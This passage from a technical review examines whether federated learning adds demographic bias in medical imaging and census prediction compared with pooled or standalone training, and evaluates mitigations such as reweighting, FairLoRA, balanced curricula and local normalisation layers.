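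| Collection | Payment with no flipped labels | Hospital with flipped labels | Hospital with unchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 6.91 | 6.07 | 7.34 |
| NIH | 5.24 | 3.03 | 7.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 7.01 | 5.85 | 7.06 |

The hospitals with flipped labels lost 12% to 42% of their payment, which would give a hospital a financial reason to check its labels. Judging from the payments, the overall AUROC fell only from about 0.819 to 0.810, so without payments the hospitals would have had much less reason to check.

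The NIH hospital with unchanged labels earned 50% more than before, although its data were no better, because it now added more to any coalition that included its badly labelled twin. The scheme therefore encourages a hospital to correct its own labels but gives it no reason to help others correct theirs.

Pandl and colleagues flipped labels at random across all patients, and the payments measure overall performance, so the experiment does not show how one hospital's labelling errors affect the gap between groups. They list this as a limitation because real errors may be more common in some groups than in others, and they suggest flipping the labels of specific groups in future work.

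## Whether federated training adds bias that pooled training would not

Pandl and colleagues begin their article by hoping that federated learning's more varied data will reduce bias and worrying that uneven data will add to it. Experiments support both expectations, largely because researchers compare the federated model with different alternatives.

A hospital that joins a network replaces its standalone model with the shared one. The resulting change in its group gap, $G$, has two parts:

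$$G_{\text{fed}} - G_{\text{alone}} = (G_{\text{pool}} - G_{\text{alone}}) + (G_{\text{fed}} - G_{\text{pool}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of learning from other hospitals' patients, which pooled training would also have. The second is the bias that federated training adds by keeping the data apart and averaging models.

### The census experiment

The main evidence for added bias comes from a 2023 study of census records. Chang and Shokri treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as 51 parties, each with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. A small neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. The parties averaged their copies of the network after every epoch. The table shows the equalized odds difference on each party's own test records, averaged over the parties and five runs.

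| Task and groups | Standalone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

Federated training raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points over standalone training on every task and came within half a point of pooled training. It narrowed the gaps for health insurance and employment about as much as pooling did. Only the income task showed added bias.

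Chang and Shokri report that federated training increased the income task's sex gap by 35% compared with standalone training. Pooling alone accounts for 0.031 of this 0.052 increase. The remaining 0.021 is about 12% of the pooled gap and smaller than the pooled model's standard deviation across runs (0.030). The gap between race groups grew by 0.036 from pooled to federated training, and this increase is clearer because the results varied less from run to run (0.013 for pooled training and 0.021 for federated).

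The race figures have a different weakness, because they compare the best- and worst-served of nine groups, some of which are tiny in many states. If a state's test records include ten people from one group and three of them earn more than $50,000, the model's sensitivity for that group can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Groups this small inflate the gap for all three kinds of training and make a small difference between the three harder to interpret.

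In theory, averaging should do more harm when the parties are less alike, and the states' shares of each group also varied more in the income data than in the other two datasets.

Four other averaging algorithms (FedProx, FedNova, FedOpt and Mime) gave almost the same sex gap in income prediction as FedAvg, between 0.199 and 0.203. A fifth, SCAFFOLD, halved the gap to 0.099 but was less accurate than the standalone models.

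### How one party's bias could reach the others

Chang and Shokri call their explanation bias propagation. They first compared each party's gain from joining federated training with the bias of its standalone model. In the income task, parties with large standalone gaps tended to get a fairer model by joining, while parties with small gaps got a more biased one.

Part of this pattern arises because the gain is the standalone gap minus the federated gap, so the standalone gap appears on both sides of the comparison. Even if the two gaps were unrelated and varied equally between parties, the correlation between the standalone gap and the gain would be 0.71. A party with 1,000 training records can also have an unusually small standalone gap by chance, and joining would then appear to widen it.

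Their next measurement avoids this problem. In every round, they computed the average both with and without party $i$'s copy of the model and tested both versions on party $j$'s records. The influence of $i$ on $j$ is

$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the fairness gap, $\theta_t$ the shared model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ the same average without $i$, and $D_j$ party $j$'s data. If $j$'s gap is 0.20 with party $i$ in the average and 0.21 without it, $i$ gets +0.01 for that round. Parties with large standalone gaps mostly had negative influence, meaning that they made the model less fair for others, and this harm added up throughout training.

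This shows the direction in which each party pushed the model, but not what the model would have been like if that party had never joined, because each removal lasts one round and the next round starts from the full average again.

The researchers then looked for the parameters responsible. Of the 1,792 parameters they examined, 104 apply directly to the sex column in the census records. Local training made these parameters larger at the most biased party and smaller at the least biased party. Averaging produced values in between, which were worse than those the least biased party would have reached alone.

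Multiplying only these 104 parameters in the finished model by 0.1 reduced the equalized odds difference from 0.198 to 0.05 and accuracy from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the difference to 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and reduced accuracy to 67%. Scaling the other parameters in the first layer barely changed the difference.

The scaling test shows where the bias is in this model, but it might also work on a pooled model, which has the same sex column. How strongly the predictions depended on that column during training is better evidence that averaging matters. At the most biased party, this dependence grew under standalone training and shrank under pooled training. Under federated training, it hardly changed after the first 100 rounds and stayed well above the pooled level.

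Chang and Shokri showed that bias spread between participants through a few parameters in a small network that took sex as an input. They list models without that input as future work. Later work sometimes states the result more generally than their experiment supports. For example, *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes this mechanism as the typical way that bias spreads between participants.

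### Two parties with opposite mixes

Abay, Zhou and colleagues (2020) also found, in an earlier experiment on tabular data, that a shared model can lean towards one party. In *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning*, they trained logistic regressions to predict income from another set of census records. When they divided the records evenly among eight parties, the federated model was at least as fair as the pooled one for both sex and race, so averaging alone added no bias in this simple case.

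The next experiment used two parties of 3,735 records each, with opposite demographic mixes. In the sex version, one party had 85%, 99% or 100% men, and the other had the same share of women. Both accuracy and fairness improved as the parties became more alike. When one party had only men and the other only women, the shared model was about as biased as the model trained on the women's records alone. The model trained on the men's records alone was much fairer, but averaging did not bring the shared model's bias halfway between the two.

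The result is consistent with the theory that complete separation does far more harm than a moderate difference, but the measurements are noisy. Abay and colleagues ran each setting three times, and at 85/15 the ratio of favourable predictions for women and men averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.55. The other fairness measures had standard deviations of about 0.2, as large as the sex gap Chang and Shokri later measured. In the 2025 experiment with six simulated X-ray hospitals, complete separation by sex changed the AUROC gap by only a few hundredths of a point.

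### Images have no column for sex

A network can infer a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so it could learn an internal signal that does the same job as the sex column in the census data. Instead of sitting in 104 reserved parameters, the signal would be spread over many that also serve other purposes, so it would be harder to find or shrink.

Whether a network uses such a signal probably depends on how much the signal improves its predictions. In the census data, sex helps predict income because men more often earn over $50,000. In a chest X-ray model, sex helps if the hospital's labels miss more disease in one sex, or if a disease is much more common in one sex. The model is more likely to use age, because many findings are more common in older patients.

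Chang and Shokri also tested models on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network had to judge whether a person was young. The equalized odds difference between the sexes was 0.219 for standalone models, 0.222 for the pooled model and 0.264 for the federated one. Federated training can therefore add bias even when, as here, the network does not receive the person's sex.

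However, the photographs were divided among the parties at random, so differences between parties cannot explain the extra 0.042. The network used batch normalisation, which makes federated and pooled training differ even when the parties' data are alike. The pooled model learned from the same photographs as the federated one but was less accurate (85.2% against 86.3%), so it may have been trained less well. In that case, the comparison measures more than the effect of averaging.

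### The skin-lesion test

The study's only medical test used magnified photographs of skin lesions from four medical centres, with 1,500 training images and 400 validation images from each. An EfficientNet, a standard image network, sorted the images into nine diagnoses. The gap here is the difference in accuracy between women and men, averaged over four runs.

| Centre | Accuracy, standalone | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, federated | Gap, standalone | Gap, pooled | Gap, federated |
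|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 67.2% | 54.6% | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 97.3% | 90.8% | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 77.0% | 78.2% | 70.2% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 53.6% | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.066 |

The average gap was 0.029 for standalone models, 0.040 for pooled models and 0.075 for federated models. At centre 3, the gap rose from 0.06 to 0.13.

But the federated model was 6 to 18 points less accurate than each centre's own model, so no centre had a reason to use it. Its accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points at every centre. At centre 2, the mean of 90.8% and standard deviation of 11.8 points are consistent with three runs at 97% and a fourth at 73%. Chang and Shokri suspect that the centres' copies of the model drifted too far apart during local training.

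Most of the gaps in the table are also close to the size expected by chance. If they come from the 400 validation images, as seems likely, each sex had around 200 images per centre. A model that is right 70% of the time for both sexes would then show an average gap of almost 0.04 by chance. Only the federated gap at centre 3 stands out. The test is therefore good evidence that unstable federated training can hurt one sex more than the other, but weak evidence about bias in a federated model that works.

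Instability is still a concern in newer work. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis* (Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a hospital with more representative data can lose performance by joining a very heterogeneous network. The study combined 398,523 X-rays of adults from several countries with 9,125 of children. To reduce the problem, it started from neural networks that had already learned general image features without labels.

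### Federated models that narrowed the gap

Most of the evidence that federated learning reduces bias in chest X-ray models comes from comparisons with single-client training, not pooled training. In the main example, *FairMed-FL*, some federated networks drew all their clients from one X-ray collection, and others mixed two. Federated training produced smaller gaps between groups than training on a single client's data, improved results for the worst-served groups, and raised overall performance. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

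The abstract calls the comparison models "centralized", but they are standalone models in the terms used here. A standalone model can do worse for women if its client has mostly men's scans. The federated model also learns from other clients' scans of women, and this alone could narrow the gap, even if averaging made the model somewhat less fair than a pooled one.

Outside imaging, *FairFML* (2024) compared all three kinds of training for predicting outcomes after cardiac arrest from patient records. It divided patients among clients by race or by age, so that the average age ranged from about 60 at one client to 80 at another. Ordinary federated averaging was fairer than the pooled and standalone models only for certain clients and measures. The census table shows roughly the same pattern, with small and inconsistent gains over pooling.

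### Results by group from two imaging networks

Two older multi-institution imaging projects also checked how well their federated models worked for different patient groups. Neither was designed to test whether federated training adds bias, and neither compared the performance gaps between groups with those of a pooled model.

The first was a 2022 competition to train a federated model that grades breast density. Schmidt, Bearce and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Fair Evaluation of Federated Learning Algorithms for Automated Breast Density Classification*. The organisers divided mammograms from a trial at 33 institutions into three simulated sites by make of machine. They scored models by kappa, which measures agreement with radiologists on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

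The seven finalists' methods worked about equally well for most race and age groups but markedly worse for Latina patients. Schmidt and colleagues think this is probably because there was less training data for this group. The site where patients were examined may also explain the gap. All seven methods did worse at site 2, which had only 9% of the training images. Their average kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements most, was 0.58 there, against 0.73 and 0.75 at the other sites. Among the test patients, 35% of Latina women came from site 2, compared with 14% of White women and 16% of Black women.

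If every group's kappa at each site equaled the site average, Latina patients would average about 0.69 and White patients 0.72. These figures are approximate because kappa values can't be averaged exactly, but they show how the distribution of patients across sites can create a gap on its own. This explanation also fits the finding that results for White, Black and Latina patients were stable at sites 1 and 3.

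It is unclear how much of site 2's disadvantage comes from federated training. The organisers could not test the pooled model on these patients because its training data included some of them. On mammograms from an outside hospital, the pooled model had an AUROC of 0.924 and the winning federated method 0.917. On a stricter kappa comparison, the pooled model scored 0.468 and the winning method 0.413, and every other finalist scored lower. A pooled model may also do worse on a machine that supplies 9% of the images.

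The second project trained models to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia and from normal lungs on chest CT. *AI Models Close to your Chest* (Lee, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) used scans of more than 10,000 patients at 21 hospitals on five continents. Pooled training performed best, and federated training came close. When the researchers shuffled all the scans and divided them evenly among simulated hospitals, the federated model was more accurate than when the scans were grouped by their real hospitals. Differences between hospitals therefore reduced performance somewhat, but the researchers did not report the loss separately for women and men.

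They also trained federated models on selected patients: only women, only people under 55, or only people 55 and over. Each model performed better on the group it was trained on, and the women-only model did much better on women. Selecting patients this way changes the make-up of the whole network, as in the pooled experiments that varied a dataset's sex ratio. It doesn't test what happens when the network includes both sexes but each hospital has mainly one.

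Lee and colleagues found another possible source of a gap between the sexes. Among correctly identified COVID-19 patients, the network's internal representations varied more for men than for women, though the difference was smaller in the older group. Men with COVID-19 may simply have more varied scans, in which case a pooled model would have the same problem.

### What remains of the disagreement

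Most of the conflict disappears when the comparator is held fixed. Across the six census comparisons and the photographs of faces, the federated gap minus the standalone gap ranged from −0.137 to +0.052, while the federated gap minus the pooled gap ranged from −0.009 to +0.042. Federated training can therefore produce a much smaller gap than standalone training and still a slightly larger one than pooled training. In a study that compares federated training only with standalone training, an improvement that comes from the extra data will usually look like a benefit of federated learning.

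The two effects can also largely cancel out. For race in the income task, learning from other states narrowed the gap by 0.028, and averaging widened it by 0.036. A state that compared the shared model only with its own would have seen the gap widen by 0.008 and concluded that joining had made almost no difference.

Studies still partly disagree on whether federated training adds bias. In three of the seven comparisons, the federated model was more biased than the pooled one, and in the other four the two were practically equal. The skin-lesion test also suggests added bias, but it has the weaknesses already described. Abay and colleagues found no added bias when parties were alike, but the face experiment did find some. For chest X-rays, neither Pandl and colleagues nor *FairMed-FL* trained one model on all the hospitals' scans, so the size of the second bracket is unknown. Moving patients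 between the six hospitals had little effect, which suggests that the bracket is small for the AUROC gap, at least when hospitals average after every epoch.

The choice of measure also explains some of the conflict. Chang and Shokri were surprised to find that the income models ranked people almost equally well within each sex, even though the equalized odds difference was about 0.2. They attribute this to imbalance in the data and consider ranking curves misleading here. Put another way, the models gave men higher scores overall, as in the earlier example with an AUROC gap of zero. The small differences in the AUROC gap that Pandl and colleagues found are therefore compatible with larger changes in missed diagnoses and false alarms.

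Even where federated and pooled models have equal gaps, a pooled dataset may be easier to repair. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that developers who cannot see the hospitals' data cannot detect a heavily skewed patient mix or correct it by adding cases. Its further claim that studies of federated learning in health care cannot provide any information about their training data is too strong. Lee and colleagues published the number of patients at each hospital and, for most hospitals, the patients' ages and the share of women. They simulated federated learning with scans they held themselves, but a hospital can release such figures without releasing any scans.

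Totals do not show everything, though. The radiologists who found that many pneumonia labels were wrong had to look at the images and the original reports. In a real federated network, each hospital would have to check its own labels this way, and a hospital with careless labelling may be the least likely to do it well.

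## Changing the training to narrow the gap

Researchers have proposed several changes to federated training that might narrow a gap between patient groups. Each addresses a particular difference between hospitals or groups, so its results are also evidence about whether that difference caused the gap.

### Reweighting by group and label

A model has a reason to use a person's sex if sex predicts the label in the training data. Reweighting removes that link by making some training examples count more than others in the loss. Abay and colleagues adapted the method to federated learning in 2020. An example from group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

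$$w(a,y) = \frac{n_a \, n_y}{n \, n_{a,y}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $n_a$ the number from the group, $n_y$ the number with the label and $n_{a,y}$ the number with both. The weight is the number of such examples one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

Suppose a party has records of 600 men and 400 women, and 240 of the men and 60 of the women earn over $50,000. If income were unrelated to sex, 120 women would earn that much, so each of the 60 gets a weight of 2. High-earning men get a weight of 0.75, lower-earning women 0.82 and lower-earning men 1.17. In the weighted data, 30% of each sex are high earners, so sex no longer helps predict income.

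Each hospital can calculate the weights from its own records, or the server can calculate them from the whole network's counts. Suppose a disease is more common in men at one hospital and more common in women by the same margin at another. The combined counts then show no link between sex and disease, so every network-wide weight is 1 and the training does not change. Local weights would remove the link at both hospitals.

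Chang and Shokri tested both versions in 2023 on their census income task. The gaps in the table are equalized odds differences.

| Training | Accuracy | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.5% | 0.198 | 0.514 |
| Weights by sex, local | 78.1% | 0.045 | 0.521 |
| Weights by sex, network-wide | 78.1% | 0.044 | 0.516 |
| Weights by race, local | 78.3% | 0.196 | 0.367 |
| Weights by race, network-wide | 78.3% | 0.204 | 0.353 |

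Reweighting by sex removed more than three quarters of the sex gap and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The remaining gap was far below the ordinary pooled model's 0.177, so most of the original gap probably came from the link between sex and income in the records. Chang and Shokri did not train a reweighted pooled model, so it is unknown whether averaging still adds bias once the link is gone.

The race gap rose slightly, but the rise is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.03), so it is weak evidence for Chang and Shokri's interpretation that fixing one gap can worsen another. Reweighting by race narrowed the race gap but left it large, possibly because some states have no high earners from a small race group, and so no records to give more weight.

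In diagnosis, the link between group and label often reflects a real difference in disease. In MIMIC-CXR, where fluid around the lungs is more common in older patients' images (28% against 16%), the formula would give each older patient's image with fluid a weight of 0.81 and each younger patient's a weight of 1.42. The model would then score older patients lower than their risk justifies, and a hospital that used one threshold for everyone would miss more of their disease. If the difference came from labelling errors instead, the weights would bring the mislabelled group's disease rate closer to that of the others, but the wrongly labelled scans would still teach the model that some ill people are healthy. The counts alone do not show whether a difference is real or comes from labelling errors.

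### Oversampling and a penalty

*Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a shortage of examples more directly. In its method, FedIDA, each hospital draws the same number of records for every combination of group and outcome. If a combination has too few, the hospital copies existing records and adds random noise to them. FedIDA also adds a penalty to the loss when the model gives different scores to people from different groups who had the same outcome.

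The test data covered 7,425 cardiac-arrest patients, split among four clients with different mixes of age and race. A logistic regression predicted each patient's neurological outcome.

| Training | AUROC | Demographic parity difference | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.885 | 0.174 | 0.180 |
| Oversampling only | 0.874 | 0.161 | 0.148 |
| Penalty only (strong) | 0.851 | 0.139 | 0.150 |
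| Both | 0.855 | 0.131 | 0.134 |

Oversampling alone achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction in the false positive gap, with about a third of the loss in AUROC. This suggests part of the gap arose because some combinations had too few examples. The penalty improved demographic parity more than oversampling did, but parity is a poor goal for diagnosis, and the penalty also lowered AUROC more.

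These records have seven predictors, and adding noise to seven numbers gives a plausible new patient, whereas adding noise to an X-ray gives a noisier picture of the same patient. The closest evidence for images is the older *FedMedICL* (2024), which simulated networks of hospitals whose disease rates and demographics, such as age mix, differed and shifted over time. Balancing the training batches worked better on average than more advanced methods. Wu and colleagues' results agree with this for tabular records, but they do not show whether it still holds for newer image models.

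### Separate parameters for each group

In the earlier two-hospital example, the split between the hospitals mattered because women and men needed different values of the same parameter. If such a conflict causes a real gap, giving each group its own parameters should help.

Training a separate model for each group is the simplest way to try to narrow the gap, but it worked much worse than one shared model in a test on hip X-rays. Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, used pooled data to train networks that outline bones in hip and knee X-rays. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect. Separate hip models for Black women, Black men, White women and White men averaged 0.659, while one model for everyone reached 0.920. The whole hip dataset contained only 94 Black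 men, so a model for them alone had very little training data.

FairLoRA, which Li and colleagues propose, separates only a small part of the network. It starts from CLIP, a large network that learned from photographs with captions, and freezes the original parameters. Each adapted layer, with original parameters $W_0$, gets a correction:

$$W = W_0 + U S_g V$$

$U$ and $V$ hold a small number of patterns (12 in the main version) that all groups share. Each group $g$ has its own $S_g$, which holds one strength per pattern. Training on a woman's scan updates the shared patterns and the women's strengths, but not the men's strengths. The server then averages the patterns and each group's strengths across hospitals.

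Li and colleagues tested FairLoRA on their benchmark, FairFedMed. Its eye-care part contains 16,681 patients from one Boston eye hospital, divided into three simulated sites with slightly different demographic mixes. The task is to detect glaucoma. All the images come from the same brand of device, and the diagnoses are based on visual field tests under the same criteria, so the sites differ mainly in their patients.

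The table compares FairLoRA with FedAvg on two-dimensional images of the back of the eye, for women and men at the second and third sites. The gaps in sensitivity and in the share of people flagged are in percentage points.

| | Site 2, FedAvg | Site 2, FairLoRA | Site 3, FedAvg | Site 3, FairLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 74.2% | 80.3% | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Equity-scaled AUC | 72.0% | 78.5% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
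| Men's AUROC | 75.8% | 79.2% | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Sensitivity gap | 3.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Gap in share flagged | 0.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

FairLoRA did better than plain averaging on overall AUROC and equity-scaled AUC but worse on both threshold-based measures of the gap. At site 3, it raised women's AUROC from about 73% to 82.2% and lowered men's by 4.6 points. Equity-scaled AUC still rose there because the higher overall AUROC outweighed the wider difference between the sexes.

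The sensitivity gaps are uncertain because each site had about 1,100 test patients, around half of them with glaucoma. With that many patients, a model equally sensitive for both sexes would show a gap of about 3 points by chance. FedAvg's gap at site 2 is no larger than that, and FairLoRA's gaps are about twice that. On three-dimensional scans, FairLoRA's sensitivity gap was about the same as FedAvg's at site 2 (5.8 against 5.9 points) and smaller at site 3 (7.5 against 9.9).

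The comparison with FedAvg also doesn't isolate the effect of group-specific strengths, because FedAvg retrained the whole network. In a separate test by race, Li and colleagues found that low-rank corrections without separate strengths for each group raised overall AUROC by 3 points and equity-scaled AUC by 6 points over a method that adapts only CLIP's text prompt. In another test, replacing the strengths for each patient's group at diagnosis with an average weighted by the groups' shares of the population lowered overall AUROC only from 83.3% to 82.8%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better way of adapting the network rather than from treating groups differently.

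For chest X-rays, Li and colleagues used 10,000 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as two sites, selected so that both had a disease rate of 40.5%. At the MIMIC-CXR site, FairLoRA's AUROC was 83.8% for women and 82.5% for men, compared with 80.7% and 76.6% for the prompt method. FairLoRA's AUROC was 86.3% for patients up to 60 and 81.6% for older patients, a gap of 4.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the prompt method. Separate strengths for older patients thus left most of the age gap in place, which fits the view that the gap does not come mainly from a conflict over parameters. The chest results include neither FedAvg nor a pooled model, so they do not show whether FairLoRA beats plain averaging on X-rays.

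### Changing how much each hospital counts

The server can also give more influence to hospitals whose models treat groups more equally. In one method that Alam and colleagues tested, each site's weight is 1 divided by its skewed error ratio, which is the error for the worst-served group divided by the error for the best-served one. Suppose there are two sites. Site A has errors of 0.10 and 0.08, so its ratio is 1.25 and its raw weight is 0.8. Site B has errors of 0.12 and 0.06, so its ratio is 2 and its raw weight is 0.5. Site A then gets 62% of the average and site B gets 38%, whatever their sizes. This should help if the gap spreads from a few biased hospitals, as bias propagation implies.

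Alam and colleagues treated the five clinical sites of an arthritis study as hospitals. At site A, 157 of 213 hip patients are Black, compared with only 5 of 129 at site B. The fairness-weighted method also adds random noise to the hospitals' updates to protect privacy, so the table includes a version with noise but no fairness weighting. Each gap is the difference in overlap between the best- and worst-served groups by race and sex.

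| Training | Hip overlap | Hip gap | Knee overlap | Knee gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.898 | 0.0093 | 0.912 | 0.0086 |
| Noise only | 0.913 | 0.0051 | 0.910 | 0.0053 |
| Noise and fairness weights | 0.892 | 0.0136 | 0.924 | 0.0126 |
| Weights by overlap | 0.957 | 0.0014 | 0.947 | 0.0019 |
| FedAvg with balanced curriculum | 0.972 | 0.0008 | 0.910 | 0.0052 |
| Pooled | 0.920 | 0.0067 | 0.924 | 0.0093 |
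| Pooled with balanced curriculum | 0.966 | 0.0004 | 0.966 | 0.0005 |

Fairness weighting widened the gap for both joints compared with FedAvg and with noise alone. One likely reason is that a site cannot measure its own fairness well. Site B's hip patients included only three Black men and two Black women, so its error ratio depended mostly on a few X-rays.

Weighting each site by its overlap score does not use patient groups, yet it narrowed the gap much more. Scores of 0.90 and 0.96 give almost equal weights, so the main change from FedAvg is that each site counts for about a fifth, whereas FedAvg gives site A 28% of the hip average and site D 16%. It is surprising that such a modest change would raise the hip overlap by 0.06. Alam and colleagues' significance tests compare scores image by image, so they do not measure how much the results would differ in a second training run.

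A variant of this method drops any site whose score is far below the others. With scores of 0.95, 0.94, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.85, the rule would drop the last site from that round. If that site had an old scanner and most of the network's elderly patients, the rule would remove the examples the shared model most needed.

### A balanced curriculum

A curriculum controls the order in which a model sees its training examples. The balanced curriculum of Alam and colleagues starts with a random fifth of the data, with the demographic groups equally represented. Each epoch adds more images, beginning with those the model already outlines well, until training covers the whole dataset. Within an epoch, images from different groups alternate. Each site applies the curriculum to its own data, and the averaging of the sites' models stays the same.

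The curriculum produced some of the smallest gaps in the study with pooled data and, for hips, with FedAvg. Since it also improved the pooled model, it probably corrects a weakness of ordinary training rather than of averaging. Alternating between groups without ordering the images by difficulty widened the pooled hip gap from 0.0067 to 0.0233, so balance alone was not enough.

The size of the effect is doubtful. The hip test set had only about 19 Black men, so a gap of 0.0004 between group averages would be unlikely unless scores hardly varied from patient to patient. The knee result for FedAvg with the curriculum is identical to the one for FedAvg with a different loss function, which suggests a copying error. All the sites followed the same research protocol, so their images and outlines were probably more alike than those of ordinary hospitals.

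### Normalisation layers that stay at the hospital

Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. FedAvg averages these statistics across hospitals along with the rest of the model, which can cause trouble when scanners differ. Suppose an internal value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on hospital A's scanner, and a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 on hospital B's. An ill patient with a value of 13 at A and one with a value of 20 at B are both 1.5 standard deviations above their hospital's mean. If the server averages the means and variances, it gets a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3.2. The patient at A is then only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the patient at B is 2.5 above it, so a later layer that uses the same cut-off for both hospitals would probably miss the patient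 at A.

In FedBN, every hospital keeps its own normalisation layers and the server averages only the other parameters. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared FedBN with 12 other methods on nine tasks in which a network outlines organs or tumours. The table shows the Dice score, another measure of overlap, at each site for three of the tasks.

| Task | FedAvg, by site | FedBN, by site |
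|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, three scanners | 68.5, 60.1, 71.6 | 76.3, 67.6, 79.2 |
| Blood vessels in the eye, six datasets | 75.0, 68.5, 70.4, 75.0, 78.1, 71.0 | 79.7, 69.6, 77.0, 75.4, 80.4, 72.2 |
| Prostate MRI, six datasets | 76.4, 86.3, 87.1, 87.2, 89.0, 78.5 | 73.9, 88.3, 87.7, 88.0, 88.1, 75.4 |

The tissue slides are the clearest test of scanner differences, because scanners define the sites. FedBN gained more than 7 points at all three sites. On prostate MRI, it did worse than FedAvg at three of six sites, including the two with the lowest scores, although the results there varied by several points between runs. Local layers do not help a site that is difficult for reasons other than image intensity, and a small site has little data to estimate its own statistics.

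Zhu and colleagues measured fairness between hospitals, not patient groups, but their results matter for groups when one group is concentrated at a hospital where the model performs poorly. In the vessel task, the difference between the third and fifth sites fell from 7.7 points to 3.4. If those two sites formed a network, and one site's share of the women differed from its share of the men by 60 points, the resulting gap between the sexes would fall from 4.6 points to 2.0. FedBN would not change a gap within a hospital in the same way, and it might remove useful information. If a hospital's average is unusual because its patients are older and sicker, subtracting that average removes part of the disease signal along with the scanner's effect.

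Keeping even more of the model local is riskier. Chang and Shokri suggested personalised training as a possible defence against bias propagation but did not test it. In Ditto, one such method in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, each hospital trains its own model while a penalty keeps it close to the shared one. At the hardest of five sites for outlining polyps in the bowel, Ditto scored 68.1, which was better than FedAvg (49.7) but worse than a standalone model (71.6). In the vessel task, Ditto scored 55.8 at one site, where FedAvg scored 78.1.

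### Children and adults in one network

Age differences are largest when a children's hospital joins a network of adult hospitals. In 2025, Lotfinia and colleagues combined X-rays of Vietnamese children, whose median age was 2, with four collections of adult X-rays. They trained models to detect pneumonia and to identify X-rays with no abnormality.

Their remedy was to start federated training from DINOv2 instead of the usual parameters learned on labelled photographs. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images by matching different views of the same picture (self-supervised learning). The idea is that better general features fit all the hospitals from the start, so the hospitals' copies of the model drift apart less. The table gives the average AUROC over the two labels, in per cent.

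| Test patients | Standalone | Federated | Federated, self-supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, Vietnam | 76.68 | 77.37 | 78.64 |
| Adults, Vietnam | 91.15 | 93.67 | 94.35 |
| Adults, NIH | 69.20 | 71.52 | 71.88 |
| Adults, Spain | 85.28 | 84.94 | 85.82 |
| Adults, Stanford | 80.99 | 79.32 | 80.30 |

Ordinary federated training did not significantly improve results for children, but training from the new starting point did. The whole gain was in pneumonia, where AUROC rose from 79.98% with the standalone model to 84.98%. AUROC for "no abnormality" fell by about one percentage point, which was not a significant change.

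Lotfinia and colleagues did not start the standalone models from self-supervised weights, so the children's hospital might have gained as much by using DINOv2 without joining the network. The server also gave all five hospitals equal weight, which favored the children's hospital by giving it 20% of the influence with only 2% of the training images.

The gap between Vietnamese children and adults still grew, from 14.5 points with standalone models to 15.7 with the self-supervised start. Both groups got better models, including the children, who were the worst-served group, but the adults gained more.

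### When one group's gain is another's loss

Chang and Shokri object that reweighting helped women in the income task at the expense of men. The same objection applies to FairLoRA's results for men at the third eye-care site and to the Stanford hospital, which did better with its own model than in the network of children and adults. The objection counts against the method if both groups could have done well, as with the levelling down described earlier. But when a single threshold divides the errors between two groups, some trade-off is unavoidable, and which errors to accept depends on the harm they do.

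Stanford could decline the shared model and keep its own, but men at the third eye-care site could not choose the model that served them better unless the hospital kept both models and used one for men and the other for women.

Hospitals may also need to close different gaps. Chang and Shokri found that many parties had a small gap for one attribute and a large one for another. A party with a large race gap gains little if the network reweights by sex. Li and colleagues built FairLoRA to handle one attribute at a time and left combinations such as race and language to future work.

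### Methods that need to know the group

Most of these methods need demographic records, and some need them after training as well.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Local reweighting | Each patient's group, inside the hospital | Nothing |
| Network-wide reweighting | The same, plus counts sent to the server | Nothing |
| FairLoRA | Each patient's group | The patient's group, or the groups' population shares |
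| Fairness-weighted averaging | Each hospital's errors by group | Nothing |
| Balanced curriculum | Each patient's group | Nothing |
| Local normalisation, self-supervised start | Nothing | Nothing |

Hospitals usually record age and sex, so these requirements matter most for race, language and ethnicity. The NIH collection has no data on race, so it could not be used in any of the race-based methods. Local reweighting is the least demanding of the methods that target a group, because no demographic data leave the hospital. In the census experiment, it worked as well as the network-wide version.

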